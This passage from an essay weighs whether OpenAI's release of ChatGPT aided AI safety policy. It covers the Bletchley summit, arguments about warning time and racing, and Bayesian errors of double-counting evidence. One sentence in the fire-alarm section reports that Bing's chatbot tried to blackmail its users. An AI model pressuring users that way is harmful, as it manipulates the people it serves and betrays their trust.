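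Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the attending governments, including those of the United States and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A week later ministers reported the other results in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Britain had launched an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and had commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international scientific report. Seven companies had published safety policies, and companies and governments had agreed on a plan to test models before and after release.

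ChatGPT was only part of the cause. GPT-4 and two public statements came out between its release and the Bletchley summit, and the British prime minister wanted the country to lead. Governments had also been working on AI for years. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* used Kingdon's framework to analyse 63 strategy documents that the US government had collected between 2016 and 2020. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, so ChatGPT could at most have caused the later changes to it.

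The same event also had different effects in different places. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. It proposes that the debate became more concerned with risk, and its preliminary findings suggest that academics were leading the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet. In Kingdon's terms, Sweden's politics stream was weak even though it had a problem stream.

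Some of the results have lasted better than others. Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025. The British institute survives as the AI Security Institute and published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026. The EU's AI Act also survives, but *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) lists a 2026 regulation that amends it. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the change postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies still publish safety policies, but Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic has dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacks adequate safeguards.

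Two years after ChatGPT's release, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the policy window had been too small for advocates' ambitions. They wanted rules for dangers that did not yet exist, such as models that could help terrorists make pathogens. Such rules impose costs at once and bring benefits later, if at all. Advocates also lost credibility when evidence suggested that some of the dangers they had stressed were still limited. Meanwhile, their opponents had organised, for example against SB 1047, a failed Californian bill on advanced models, and would find it easier to organise again.

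Leicht thought the safety institutes were the main success, because they built expertise without provoking much resistance. He doubted that all the advocacy had made comprehensive safety laws by 2028 much more likely. If he is right, the window was worth much less than the excitement of 2023 suggested. Part of that shortfall may be due to how advocates used the window, so anyone judging OpenAI's release has to separate the opportunity it created from what others did with it.

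### The case for giving OpenAI credit

OpenAI made its case for gradual deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the February 2023 essay that the pause letter quoted. It argued that a company that works in secret until it has an extremely powerful system gets only one chance to make that system safe, and everyone else has to adapt at once. Releasing weaker systems along the way lets the company learn from its mistakes while they do less harm, and gives governments time to write rules.

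This depends on weak systems resembling strong ones enough for the lessons to carry over. OpenAI later made that assumption explicit in *How we think about safety and alignment*, where it said it now saw the first human-level AI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If human-level AI instead arrived in a sudden jump, OpenAI reasoned, the only way to prepare would be to practise for that moment, and it would make sense to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant. OpenAI said it had taken this approach in 2019, when it at first held back its language model GPT-2.

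Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was already gradual deployment, and that many safety experts had approved of the care it took given what people knew then. His verdict is ex ante, and the fact that GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless doesn't make the caution of 2019 a mistake.

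Some of the learning doesn't require a public release. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described giving a limited number of its staff a model that could work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests. The company presented this as support for iterative deployment, but it learned these lessons without attracting investors or alarming rivals. Millions of users will find faults that a few employees don't. Still, only a public release can alarm the public, so the case for credit depends heavily on how valuable that alarm is.

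Critch valued it highly. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* he also praised OpenAI for being transparent about its products and plans, and he thought its testimony to Congress had helped people face the risk. He compared much of the criticism of OpenAI to shooting the messenger. Critics found OpenAI easy to attack because anyone could use its products and read its statements, and he feared other companies would learn to say less. Critch had also signed the pause letter, which is consistent with his praise because someone can think that past releases did good and that the next ones should wait.

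Joshua Achiam came to a similar view from the opposite starting point. He worked at OpenAI and had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return after the board dismissed him in November 2023. A week after the dismissal, Achiam defended Altman's safety record in a series of posts and disclosed that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI's success.

Achiam wrote that in 2019 he had been a firm "no" whenever colleagues discussed commercialising AI. He wanted OpenAI to do pure research and to remove most of the danger from human-level AI before anybody used it. In 2020 he told Altman in front of colleagues that releasing something was a terrible idea, and Altman responded by asking for his advice. But Achiam also believed that the public should have a say in how AI was used, and he had no answer to the obvious problem that only a few people understood it.

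The releases changed Achiam's mind. He thought ChatGPT and the earlier service for developers had taught OpenAI an enormous amount about safety. They had also resolved his difficulty about public input. He regards safety as a negotiation about acceptable risk among everyone the technology affects, and people can't negotiate over something they have never heard of. He felt more relaxed about the future because so many people were now paying attention, which he said was "pretty much *only*" possible because of Altman's decisions.

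Achiam's change of mind carries some weight because he had opposed the releases to Altman's face. But colleagues who still opposed them had less reason to stay, and many safety-minded employees had left, mostly to join Anthropic. A survey of those who remained would therefore make the releases look better than a survey of everyone who was there in 2019. Achiam also claimed that only Altman's decisions could have produced the public's interest, but he didn't say what he thought would have happened without them.

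### Would the alarm have come anyway?

A reader of Critch's essay passed on an objection from a private discussion. A good result that follows a release isn't necessarily a gain from it, because it might have happened anyway. Suppose nobody had released GPT-4, and AI had advanced more slowly because companies were racing less. Some other system would eventually have frightened the public. If AI was no more advanced by then than it was in 2023, governments would have had as much of its development still ahead of them, only at a later date. In that case, releasing GPT-4 gained nothing by alarming the public, and it still did harm by intensifying the race.

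Whether a strategy earns credit for the window depends on how far AI had advanced when governments began paying attention. It isn't enough to show that they began in 2023 rather than, say, 2026.

The reader who passed on the objection thought it framed the question correctly but wasn't sure of its conclusion. Google and others were probably only about six months from releasing their own chatbots. But if ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 had not followed one another so quickly, people might have got used to each small advance and never felt alarmed. The alarm would then depend on the speed of progress as well as the stage it had reached. This is a problem for OpenAI's defenders, because critics mean the same speed when they talk about a race, and it may have reduced the time available as well as increasing the alarm.

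Google's behaviour is a better reason to give OpenAI some credit. Before ChatGPT, Google had built PaLM, which another participant thought was probably the most powerful language model in the world at one point, but had not turned it into a product. If companies had kept building stronger models in private, the public would have first used a good chatbot at a later and more dangerous stage. But the participant doubted that Google would have held back for long. How much credit OpenAI deserves for this depends on how long companies would have kept their models private and how far AI would have advanced in that time.

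Some participants thought the release of ChatGPT could not have raised alarm about AI without also creating hype. They argued that a wave of investment would inevitably follow once AI reached a certain level, and that it was better for this to happen early, while computing power was still expensive and there was more time to regulate. A critic replied that safety researchers already had access to earlier models and were doing good work on them, so the release gave them few new opportunities and left them less time.

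Another participant objected that if OpenAI deserves praise because ChatGPT's failures showed the public how hard AI is to control, then by the same reasoning Microsoft deserves even more for Bing, which failed more spectacularly. A respondent argued that Bing looked rushed and botched, so people could blame Microsoft's carelessness. ChatGPT seemed to come from a company that was trying hard to make it safe and still often failed, which ought to worry people more. The respondent admitted to not having checked this with anyone outside the field. The reply also covers only how well each product alerted the public to the risk, and a grader would have to subtract the harm each product did before praising either company.

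Leicht raised the same doubt about 2023. He argued that on many paths to dangerous AI, medium-sized harms would come first and alert governments anyway. He conceded that this reasoning is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, because there might then be no warning before the disaster, and an early alarm over a harmless chatbot would be worth much more.

### Two toy worlds

One reader of Critch's essay, who blamed OpenAI for the loss of several years, had imagined two extreme worlds. In one, cheap computing power brings human-level AI, and in the other, a series of discoveries does. These two worlds also show when an early alarm is beneficial.

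Suppose that computing power determines how fast AI advances, and that human-level AI arrives in 2040 whatever any company does. People see their first impressive chatbot in 2023 with OpenAI and in 2028 without it. The earlier release gives them seventeen years of warning instead of twelve and doesn't make human-level AI arrive any sooner, so OpenAI deserves full credit in this case.

Now suppose the pace of AI progress depends on insights. OpenAI discovers the large language model five years early and shows everybody else that the approach works, so human-level AI comes in 2035 instead of 2040. People get twelve years of warning either way, but they have five fewer years in total before it arrives. The reader thought that crediting OpenAI for the alarm in this case would mean thanking it for bad news it had helped bring about.

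The reader thought the real world was closer to this one. They conceded that OpenAI was probably better than most of the companies that might have built human-level AI in its place, perhaps better than nine in ten, but did not think this made up for the lost time.

Others in the thread replied that not all years are equally useful. Before language models existed, much writing about AI safety assumed that advanced AI would behave like a conventional computer program pursuing a fixed goal, but language models turned out to be quite different. If most of the earlier research was going to lead nowhere, extra years of it would have been worth little, and useful preparation could begin only once there were language models to study.

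A little algebra shows how far this reply goes. Let *c* be the number of years by which OpenAI brought chatbots forward, and *d* the number of years by which it brought human-level AI forward. Let *w* be the value of a year of preparation before chatbots, counting a year after chatbots as 1. OpenAI's work takes away *c* years of the early kind, which costs *wc*. It changes the number of later years by *c* − *d*. The net effect on preparation is therefore

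*c* − *d* − *wc*

Where computing power sets the pace, *d* is zero and the net effect is (1 − *w*)*c*, which is a gain whenever later years are worth more than earlier ones. Where insights set the pace, *d* equals *c* and the net effect is −*wc*. The reply can at most reduce that loss to zero, which happens if early research was worthless and *w* is zero. Halfway between these cases, where *d* is half of *c*, OpenAI did good only if an early year was worth less than half a later one.

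One participant pointed out that the dispute depended on whether language models were already on the path to human-level AI. The person who first suggested that preparation time was what mattered had hoped they were not, or not closely, in which case the warning could come much earlier and the danger only a little earlier. The participant guessed that language models always appear a fairly predictable time before human-level AI, because they are impressive and useful enough to drive its development. In that case *d* is close to *c*, and the release adds little or no warning time.

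All of this assumes that people would have used the lost years well. An outside critic of the AI safety movement has argued that its members never explain why slower development would be more careful. The critic also predicted that if the movement persuaded the US government that AI was decisive for humanity's future, the government would develop AI for the military instead of stopping it. A reader replied that most supporters of delay want time for technical research, which accumulates whether or not institutions become wiser. This answers the objection only if such research is making progress, and *w* measures that progress for the years before chatbots.

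Another writer imagined a history without any AI safety movement, DeepMind, or OpenAI. Language models take over office work in 2025, and nobody discusses catastrophe. Companies discover late how much they gain from making models bigger, and by then they have much better chips, so progress in 2027 is sudden and poorly supervised. The writer acknowledged that a story is not evidence. The story also removes far more than the launch of ChatGPT, which OpenAI could have withheld while keeping its safety researchers and its concern about the risk. But it shows how a delay could make the final stage faster, leaving less time when time would be most useful.

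### Alexander's three arguments for speed

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander reconstructed three arguments that people at OpenAI might believe if they thought rapid progress was good for safety. He based them on debates he had heard and admitted that he had not asked people at OpenAI.

In the race argument, a responsible company is two years ahead of its irresponsible rivals, so it can slow down for two years at any time before they catch up. Slowing down just before AI becomes dangerous would give researchers two more years to study systems that could build weapons, which is worth more than two more years now with chatbots that sometimes say offensive things. The company should therefore hurry now and slow down later.

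The compute argument is about the gap between AI slightly smarter than people and AI far beyond them, which Alexander illustrated with IQs of 200 and 1,000. A machine at 200 would be dangerous enough for researchers to learn something from it and might help with their work, so they want as long as possible before it reaches 1,000. If scientists have already found the efficient ways to build AI by the time it reaches 200, further progress will need bigger computers, which take a long time to pay for and are hard to hide. But if easy improvements remain, the machine might find them and improve itself before anyone notices. On this view, doing the research early slows progress through the dangerous period.

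According to the fire alarm argument, people will respond seriously only after AI does something frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone. Researchers and governments could do much more with five years between that event and superintelligence than with five months. Moving faster now might lengthen that interval, for the reasons given in the race and compute arguments. Without those reasons, the fire alarm argument doesn't support moving faster, because speed might bring the alarm and the danger forward by the same amount.

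Alexander was sceptical of all three. A company can't save up a lead it can't keep. DeepMind once seemed far ahead, but OpenAI caught up. A few months after OpenAI's GPT models appeared, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator DALL-E. The research had moved everybody forward. ChatGPT weakens the race argument further, because a public success shows rivals what to copy. OpenAI later wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that an organisation should make it possible for the world to slow frontier development together when needed. That aim is sensible, but a company with a secure lead could slow down on its own, so OpenAI may not be counting on having one.

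The compute argument is harder to dismiss because nobody knows how many easy improvements are left, but it depends on computing power growing slowly whatever companies do. ChatGPT attracted billions of dollars, and AI companies spend much of their money on computers. A release can therefore speed up the growth of computing power and remove the protection that slow growth was supposed to provide later.

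Events supported the fire alarm argument more than Alexander expected. He remarked that when Bing's chatbot tried to blackmail its users, nobody came to harm and everyone laughed it off. Yet within nine months governments were meeting at Bletchley, even though AI had not killed anybody with a drone. A fairly mild fright was enough to start a political response but not to produce strong laws, and the argument depends on the response doing some good.

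The value of later time is uncertain too. The alignment researchers Alexander had spoken to already had enough work with existing models and wanted to understand them before the next generation arrived. One said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. In the terms above, *w* was low in 2018 and had risen considerably by early 2023, so the case for building the first large language models quickly is stronger than the case for hurrying after ChatGPT.

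Alexander's last objection was that too much has to go right. The leading company must keep its lead, slow down when the time comes and spend the extra time on safety, and the government must respond sensibly to a crisis. Suppose each of these four has a 70% chance of happening if the others do. The plan then works about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The time lost at the beginning is lost whether or not the plan works, so when it does work, it must gain more than four times that much time to break even.

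### Weighing the window against the lost time

Imagine that a grader accepts that the release both opened a useful window and cost some time. Let *p* be the risk of an AI catastrophe without the release. The grader estimates that the window removes 5% of this risk and that the lost time adds 3% of it. These figures are invented, but they show how the verdict works:

net reduction in risk = 0.05*p* − 0.03*p* = 0.02*p*

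The release reduces the risk by 0.2 percentage points if *p* is 10% and by 0.4 points if *p* is 20%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, even the smaller reduction avoids 16 million deaths on average.

Doubling *p* doubled the benefit but didn't turn it into a harm. If the two percentages were swapped, the release would be harmful at both levels of risk and twice as harmful at the higher one. A pessimist and an optimist who agree on the two fractions must therefore agree on whether the release helped. Anyone who concludes that the release was bad because the risk now seems much higher still has to explain why the higher risk changes one of the fractions.

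Shorter timelines can supply that step, and they can affect both fractions. If the grader had expected twenty years before superintelligence and now expects eight, as in the Metaculus forecasts, the same number of lost weeks is two and a half times as large a share of the remaining time. If the added risk is proportional to that share, it rises from 3% to 7.5%.

The window could become less valuable because governments are slow. If useful rules take four years to come into force, they would cover sixteen years of a twenty-year period (80%) but only four years of an eight-year period (50%). If the benefit is proportional to the time covered, it falls from 5% to about 3.1%.

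On the other hand, the window could become more valuable because there will be fewer chances to open another. With twenty years to go, some later scandal would probably have woken governments anyway. With eight, the window of 2023 might be one of the last that leaves time to act. OpenAI made a related point in 2026, when it described "a closing window to establish durable safeguards". Suppose that this consideration outweighs the slowness of governments and doubles the window's benefit to 10%. The possible verdicts are then:

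| Risk the window removes | Risk the lost time adds | Net effect if *p* is 10% | Net effect if *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of *p* | 3% of *p* | 0.2 points less risk | 0.4 points less risk |
| 5% of *p* | 7.5% of *p* | 0.25 points more risk | 0.5 points more risk |
| 3.1% of *p* | 7.5% of *p* | 0.44 points more risk | 0.88 points more risk |
| 10% of *p* | 7.5% of *p* | 0.25 points less risk | 0.5 points less risk |

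Moving across a row makes the effect larger, but only moving between rows can change a benefit into a harm. A grader whose estimate of *p* rose because timelines shortened has to do both, and can't know the new verdict without working out how the shorter timelines affected the policy window. If *p* rose for another reason, such as a discovery that alignment is harder than expected, the grader still has to ask whether that reason makes losing a month more harmful or a new law less effective.

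## When Bayesian reasoning allows one event to be used twice

Probability theory allows a grader to use ChatGPT's release both to revise timelines and to judge OpenAI's decision to release it, provided the grader updates on the event only once. The grader can then draw any number of conclusions from the updated beliefs.

### One update, two conclusions

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should move a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. Someone who gives a claim a 30% chance of being true gives it odds of 3 to 7, or 3/7. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The rule is a single multiplication:

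new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above one raises the odds, a ratio below one lowers them, and a ratio of exactly one leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot. A grader named Clara thinks advanced AI is either close, with probability 0.3, or distant, with probability 0.7. If AI is close, she gives the chatbot a 0.6 probability of being a great success, since the technology behind it is probably good. If AI is distant, she gives it 0.2. She values the release at +4 if AI is close, because governments would get a warning they urgently need, and at −6 if AI is distant, because it would start a race long before anyone needed the warning. For simplicity, she uses these values whether or not the chatbot succeeds.

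If *p* is the probability that AI is close, the average value of the release is

4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6

The release breaks even when *p* is 0.6. Before the launch *p* is only 0.3, so the value is −3.0 and Clara's ex ante verdict is that the company should not go ahead.

The company goes ahead anyway, and the chatbot succeeds. Success was three times as probable if AI is close (0.6 ÷ 0.2), so Clara's odds that AI is close rise from 3/7 to 9/7, a probability of 9/16, or 0.5625. The expected value of the release rises to −0.375, so she still thinks it did harm on average, but only a little.

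Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 worlds that fit Clara's beliefs, AI is close in 300, and the chatbot succeeds in 180 of those. AI is distant in the other 700, and the chatbot succeeds in 140. The chatbot succeeds in 320 worlds in total, and AI is close in 180 of them, or 56.25%.

Clara has used the chatbot's success both to shorten her timelines and to soften her verdict, but she has not counted it twice, because she drew both conclusions from the same updated probability. *Rejoinder* (Bayarri and Castellanos, 2007) makes this point about a posterior distribution, the set of probabilities someone holds after an update. Calculating its mean and variance describes two features of the distribution and doesn't use the data twice. Similarly, a teacher who has marked a set of exams can report both the average mark and how widely the marks vary without marking anything again.

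Robert (2011), in *Error and Inference*, stated the general principle that a Bayesian should use the data once, to form the posterior, and then use the posterior to make decisions. He admitted that practice is messier, because a statistician with too many possible models to examine may use the data to rule some out early and then use the same data to compare the rest. A grader can do the same, for example by using ChatGPT as the reason to drop every scenario in which language models are a dead end, and then counting it again when weighing the remaining scenarios.

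### The second update

A year later, Clara writes an essay on whether the release was wise. She starts from her current belief, 0.5625, recalls the chatbot's success, and multiplies her odds by three again. They rise from 9/7 to 27/7, a probability of 0.794, and the value of the release becomes +1.94. Her verdict changes from harmful to beneficial, although she has learned nothing since the first update.

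Her new figures would be correct if a second company had independently built a chatbot that also succeeded. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) explains that two independent pieces of evidence each contribute a likelihood ratio, and the ratios multiply. Squaring the ratio for one piece of evidence treats it as two. The paper gives the example of a detective who finds an expensive earring and strands of hair at a murder scene and announces that a rich lady visiting the manor is the most likely killer. He can't then count the earring and hair again as further evidence against her, because they are why he suspected her.

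Clara's second update would have done no harm if she had used Bayes' rule correctly. *On Econometric Inference and Multiple Use of the Same Data* (Holcblat and Grønneberg, 2018) shows that once someone knows the data, the data have probability one under every hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is then one, so the second update changes nothing. Clara mistakenly reused 0.6 and 0.2, which are probabilities for someone who doesn't yet know whether the chatbot succeeded.

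Clara can also see before the launch that counting the result twice would be a mistake. She can work out that the chatbot has a 32% chance of success. If it succeeds, she will believe that AI is close with probability 0.5625, and if it flops, with probability 0.176. The average of these, weighted by how likely each result is, is 0.3, the same as her current probability. If she planned to count the result twice, she would end up at either 0.794 or 0.097, and the weighted average would be 0.32. Before seeing any evidence, she would expect her probability to rise, in which case she should have raised it already.

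### When the strategy helped to produce the event

Clara's likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.2 leave out how the company releases the chatbot. Suppose it makes the chatbot free, gives it a simple chat window and lets anyone sign up. Many people might use it even if the technology is far from advanced AI. With this kind of release, she puts the probability of success at 0.9 if AI is close and 0.6 if it is distant.

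The likelihood ratio is now 1.5 instead of 3, so her odds rise only from 3/7 to 4.5/7, a probability of 0.391, and the value of the release is −2.09. She learns less about AI from the same success because the company's strategy made it likely in either case.

A strategy that makes success almost certain under both hypotheses must weaken success as evidence, because neither probability can go above one and so the ratio between them shrinks towards one. But if the release had raised the two probabilities in proportion, from 0.6 to 0.9 and from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio would still be 3. A strategy that makes success likely also makes failure more informative. After a flop following the generous release, Clara's probability that AI is close would fall to 0.097, compared with 0.176 after a flop under her original likelihoods.

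If Christiano was right that ChatGPT owed much of its success to being easy for ordinary people to use, its popularity is weaker evidence of short timelines than the quality of its answers is. Someone who ignores this will shorten their timelines too much, which will also distort their verdict. If Clara made this mistake, she would value the release at −0.375 instead of −2.09, which is too favorable to the company.

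### Worrall's rule

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a closely related question: when scientists adjust a theory until it matches some data, as they often do, does the match count in the theory's favour? The philosopher John Worrall thinks it does not. Robert quotes him as writing that "you can't use the same fact twice", once to construct a theory and again to support it.

For Worrall, a theory can be supported by facts that were known before it was proposed. General relativity, for example, gets strong support from explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. *The UN Charter* (2011), a blog post by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, separates three ways in which a fact can be new to a theory. Either nobody knew the fact before, or no rival theory covered it, or nobody used it to build the theory. Mayo calls the third "use novelty",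 the "UN" of the title, and credits Worrall with the best account of it. He thinks the main fault of the creationist account of fossils is that creationists used the fossils to construct it, not that people already knew about them.

Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, illustrate the rule with the planets, which sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Astronomers adjusted Ptolemy's Earth-centred theory to reproduce this motion, whereas it follows from the basic layout of Copernicus's Sun-centred theory. According to Worrall, the backward motion supports the adjusted version of Ptolemy's theory over other versions of it, but doesn't support the general idea that the planets circle the Earth.

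His reason, in a passage that Votsis quotes in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, is that people can build any core idea into a system that has the right consequences. If fitting the evidence were enough, the evidence would never favour one core idea over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes explained the same intuition differently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*. People who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. A theory built just to fit the data has no such support, so in Bayesian terms it starts with lower odds.

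Suppose a critic of OpenAI believes that safety-minded companies speed up AI, but hasn't decided by how much. She uses the investment boom after ChatGPT to estimate a speedup of six months, then cites the same boom as evidence for her original belief. Worrall would say that the boom may support six months over two months or two years, but can't support the belief itself.

### A defence from climate science

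Climate scientists face this problem whenever they tune a model. Aerosols, small airborne particles from factories and other sources, cool the climate, but nobody knows exactly how much. Scientists try different values and keep those that best reproduce past temperatures. Many think they must then test the model on other data. Steele and Werndl argued in a 2013 paper that Bayesian reasoning doesn't require this.

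One of their examples is a study by Harvey and Kaufmann, who compared two families of climate models against the warming of the past two and a half centuries. One family included natural and human influences on the climate, and the other included only human ones. In both, the researchers had to tune the strength of aerosol cooling and the amount of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They found the version that best matched the temperature record and the versions that did not fit significantly worse.

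All of these versions came from the family with both kinds of influence. Harvey and Kaufmann concluded that this family reproduced past temperatures better. They also used the record of those temperatures to narrow the range for aerosol cooling from between 0 and −3 to between 0 and −1.5. So they used the record both to tune the models and to choose between the families. Worrall's rule forbids this, but Steele and Werndl thought Harvey and Kaufmann were right to do it.

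They argue that the probability of the data under a general theory is an average over the theory's versions, weighted by how plausible each version was beforehand. A theory can therefore gain support during tuning if its versions fit the data better on average than a rival's, or if the versions that fit best were more plausible to begin with.

Clara's example works in the same way if "AI is close" covers two more specific possibilities. Suppose she thinks that if advanced AI is close, it is equally likely to be less than five years away or five to ten years away. The chatbot's probability of success is 0.8 if AI is less than five years away and 0.4 if it is five to ten years away, which average to the 0.6 she used before.

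| Hypothesis | Before the launch | Probability of success | After the success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than five years | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.375 |
| Five to ten years | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.1875 |
| More than ten years | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.4375 |

The success tunes Clara's belief about the date, because AI in less than five years (0.375) is now twice as likely as AI in five to ten (0.1875). In the same update, the success also supports the general claim that AI is close, whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5625, the sum of those two figures and the same total as before.

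Worrall's rule does hold in some special cases, as Steele and Werndl showed in their later paper. They considered two formulas that relate one quantity to two others, each with three adjustable numbers. Any three measurements that the formulas can match are just enough to determine those numbers, so both formulas fit the first three measurements perfectly, and the fit gives no reason to prefer either. The fourth measurement is 10. One formula gives exactly 10 and the other gives about 11.1, so only the fourth measurement gives a reason to prefer one of them.

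The philosopher Gerhard Schurz argued that Worrall's examples all involve theories that people could have adjusted to fit any possible data equally well. Such a theory gives every outcome the same probability, so no outcome can support it. The theories in Harvey and Kaufmann's study couldn't be adjusted this freely. Even after adjustment, the human-only models didn't fit the temperature record as well as the others did.

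### Does it depend on the theory of evidence?

Steele and Werndl's first paper relied mainly on Bayesian reasoning. Their later paper also considered other accounts of confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a theory. They concluded that whether scientists may reuse data, and under what conditions, depends on which account they adopt.

Classical statistical testing, like Bayesian reasoning, allows people to use the same data twice. People who use it judge a procedure by how often it would mislead them if they repeated it many times. Steele and Werndl give the example of a study by Willett and colleagues of changes in humidity between 1973 and 2003. The researchers estimated how strongly humidity had responded to human and natural influences, and both responses were clearly different from zero. They then used the same data to reject models that included only natural influences.

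In a third approach, model selection, researchers look for the model that will best predict new data. They can also use all their data for tuning, but they correct for how easily a flexible model fits its own data, either by testing on data they held back or by penalizing flexibility. Steele and Werndl give an example with six measurements. A model with three adjustable numbers fits them slightly better than a model with two, with an average squared error of 84.8 compared with 86.3. A standard formula, the Akaike criterion, then adds a penalty of 1.5 to the more flexible model's score and 0.67 to the simpler one's. The totals are 5.14 and 4.31, and since lower is better, the criterion favors the simpler model.

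None of these approaches fully supports Worrall's rule. Mayo (2014) had also argued that the important question is whether reusing the data changes how much evidence the fit between data and hypothesis provides. By her standard, a hypothesis earns support by passing a severe test, one it would very probably have failed if it were false. A theory adjusted to match the data often hasn't passed such a test, but sometimes it has.

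This reasoning gives a less strict answer than Worrall's in the case of the critic of OpenAI. She believes that safety-minded companies speed up AI, and the boom supports this belief if it was more probable under the belief than under the alternative, averaged over all versions of each. But if she would have explained a quiet year by saying that the effect takes longer to appear, her theory could have fit almost any outcome, so the boom supports it very little.

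### From climate models to strategies

Defenders of early release can make the same mistake as the critic. Suppose a defender says that ChatGPT proved the value of early release by alerting governments, but would have said it proved early release harmless if governments had ignored it. This theory fits both outcomes, so what governments actually did doesn't support it.

A starting probability may also already contain the evidence. Steele and Werndl note that climate scientists can unwittingly tune a model with data that had already shaped their initial assumptions. Likewise, someone who first thought about AI risk in 2024 probably had ChatGPT in mind from the beginning. If she then treats ChatGPT's release as new evidence, she updates on it a second time without having noticed the first. She can avoid this by starting from what she would have believed without ChatGPT, although Steele and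 Werndl admit that nobody is sure how to work that out. Forecasts recorded before the release, such as the Metaculus dates from October 2022, can help her estimate it.

The comparison with climate science has limits. A climate model has no effect on the temperature record that scientists test it against, while OpenAI's strategy helped make ChatGPT a success. A grader therefore has to estimate how probable that success was given the strategy, as Clara did when she replaced 0.6 and 0.2 with 0.9 and 0.6. Climate scientists can also compute how well their models fit thousands of measurements, and can hold some back, whereas a grader has one launch and has to guess the likelihoods. The Akaike penalty doesn't help, since it assumes many independent measurements of the same kind.

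Evidence about the world doesn't settle how good a strategy was, because that also depends on how people value the outcomes. Suppose Clara's colleague agrees with all her probabilities but thinks an unneeded race would be less harmful, so he values the release at −2 instead of −6 if AI is distant. After the single update, he values the release at +1.375, while she values it at −0.375. The chatbot's success doesn't show which of them is right about the harm of a race.

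### Three errors in one example

Clara's second update is the clearest error. It raises her probability from 0.5625 to 0.794, past the break-even point of 0.6, and so turns a slightly unfavourable verdict into a clearly favourable one. The harm from double counting depends on how close the grader was to the break-even point. If Clara had started at 0.1, two updates would have taken her only to 0.5, and she would still have opposed the release.

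A grader can also count the event only once but still make a mistake, by judging the decision with today's beliefs instead of those people held when it was made. Suppose Clara wants to know whether the company acted sensibly, and she uses her current estimate of 0.5625. She gets −0.375 and concludes that the decision was a close call. But if the company had the same information as Clara before the launch, it should have used 0.3 and got −3.0. Clara's figure is the correct ex post verdict, but her question calls for the ex ante one, and people easily confuse the two once they know the outcome.

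Stronger evidence would make this confusion worse. If the chatbot's success had been four times as probable with AI close as with AI far off, Clara's estimate would have risen to 0.632 after one proper update, and the release would have been worth +0.32 ex post. An ex post verdict can therefore be favourable without double counting. The ex ante verdict would still be −3.0, so the release would have been a bad bet even though it paid off.

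The last error is to treat a favourable verdict as new evidence for the risk model that produced it. After her second update, Clara might reason that the release did good, that it could have done good only if AI is close, and that AI is therefore even more likely to be close. If she triples her odds for this reason, they reach 81/7, which is a probability of 0.920 and a value of +3.20. But +1.94 was only her estimate of how much good the release did on average. She calculated it by putting 0.794 into 10*p* − 6, so it isn't new evidence about *p*.

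| Error | Correct probability and value | Clara's probability and value |
|---|---|---|
| Updating twice on the success | 0.5625, −0.375 | 0.794, +1.94 |
| Using today's beliefs to judge the decision | 0.3, −3.0 | 0.5625, −0.375 |
| Treating the verdict as evidence | 0.5625, −0.375 | 0.920, +3.20 |

A grader can make the mistake of treating a verdict as evidence even if every earlier step was sound. If Clara's colleague had started with an estimate of 0.4 and used her values, one proper update would have taken him to 0.667 and a value of +0.67. He would still be wrong to cite that verdict as a reason to think AI is close. He could properly update again if he saw what the release had done, such as prompting a law that prevented an accident, because he couldn't have deduced that from his estimate.

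### Many reports of one event

People often count an event twice because they hear about it from several people. A grader might read a forecaster, a newspaper columnist and a minister who all say that AI is closer than they had thought, and treat this as three pieces of evidence when all three are reacting to ChatGPT. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested how well language models handle reports that share a source.

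The researchers gave each model a question with two possible answers, a starting probability and six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompts stated how much the reports from one source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three if their errors are independent, but as only one if they are copies. Partly dependent reports fall in between. When the correlation between them was 0.3, for example, three agreeing reports counted as about 1.7 independent ones.

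Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly without special instructions. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports, and it counted three copies of the same report as about 2.9 separate reports. GPT-6 Luna gave agreeing reports too little weight and stayed too close to the starting probability.

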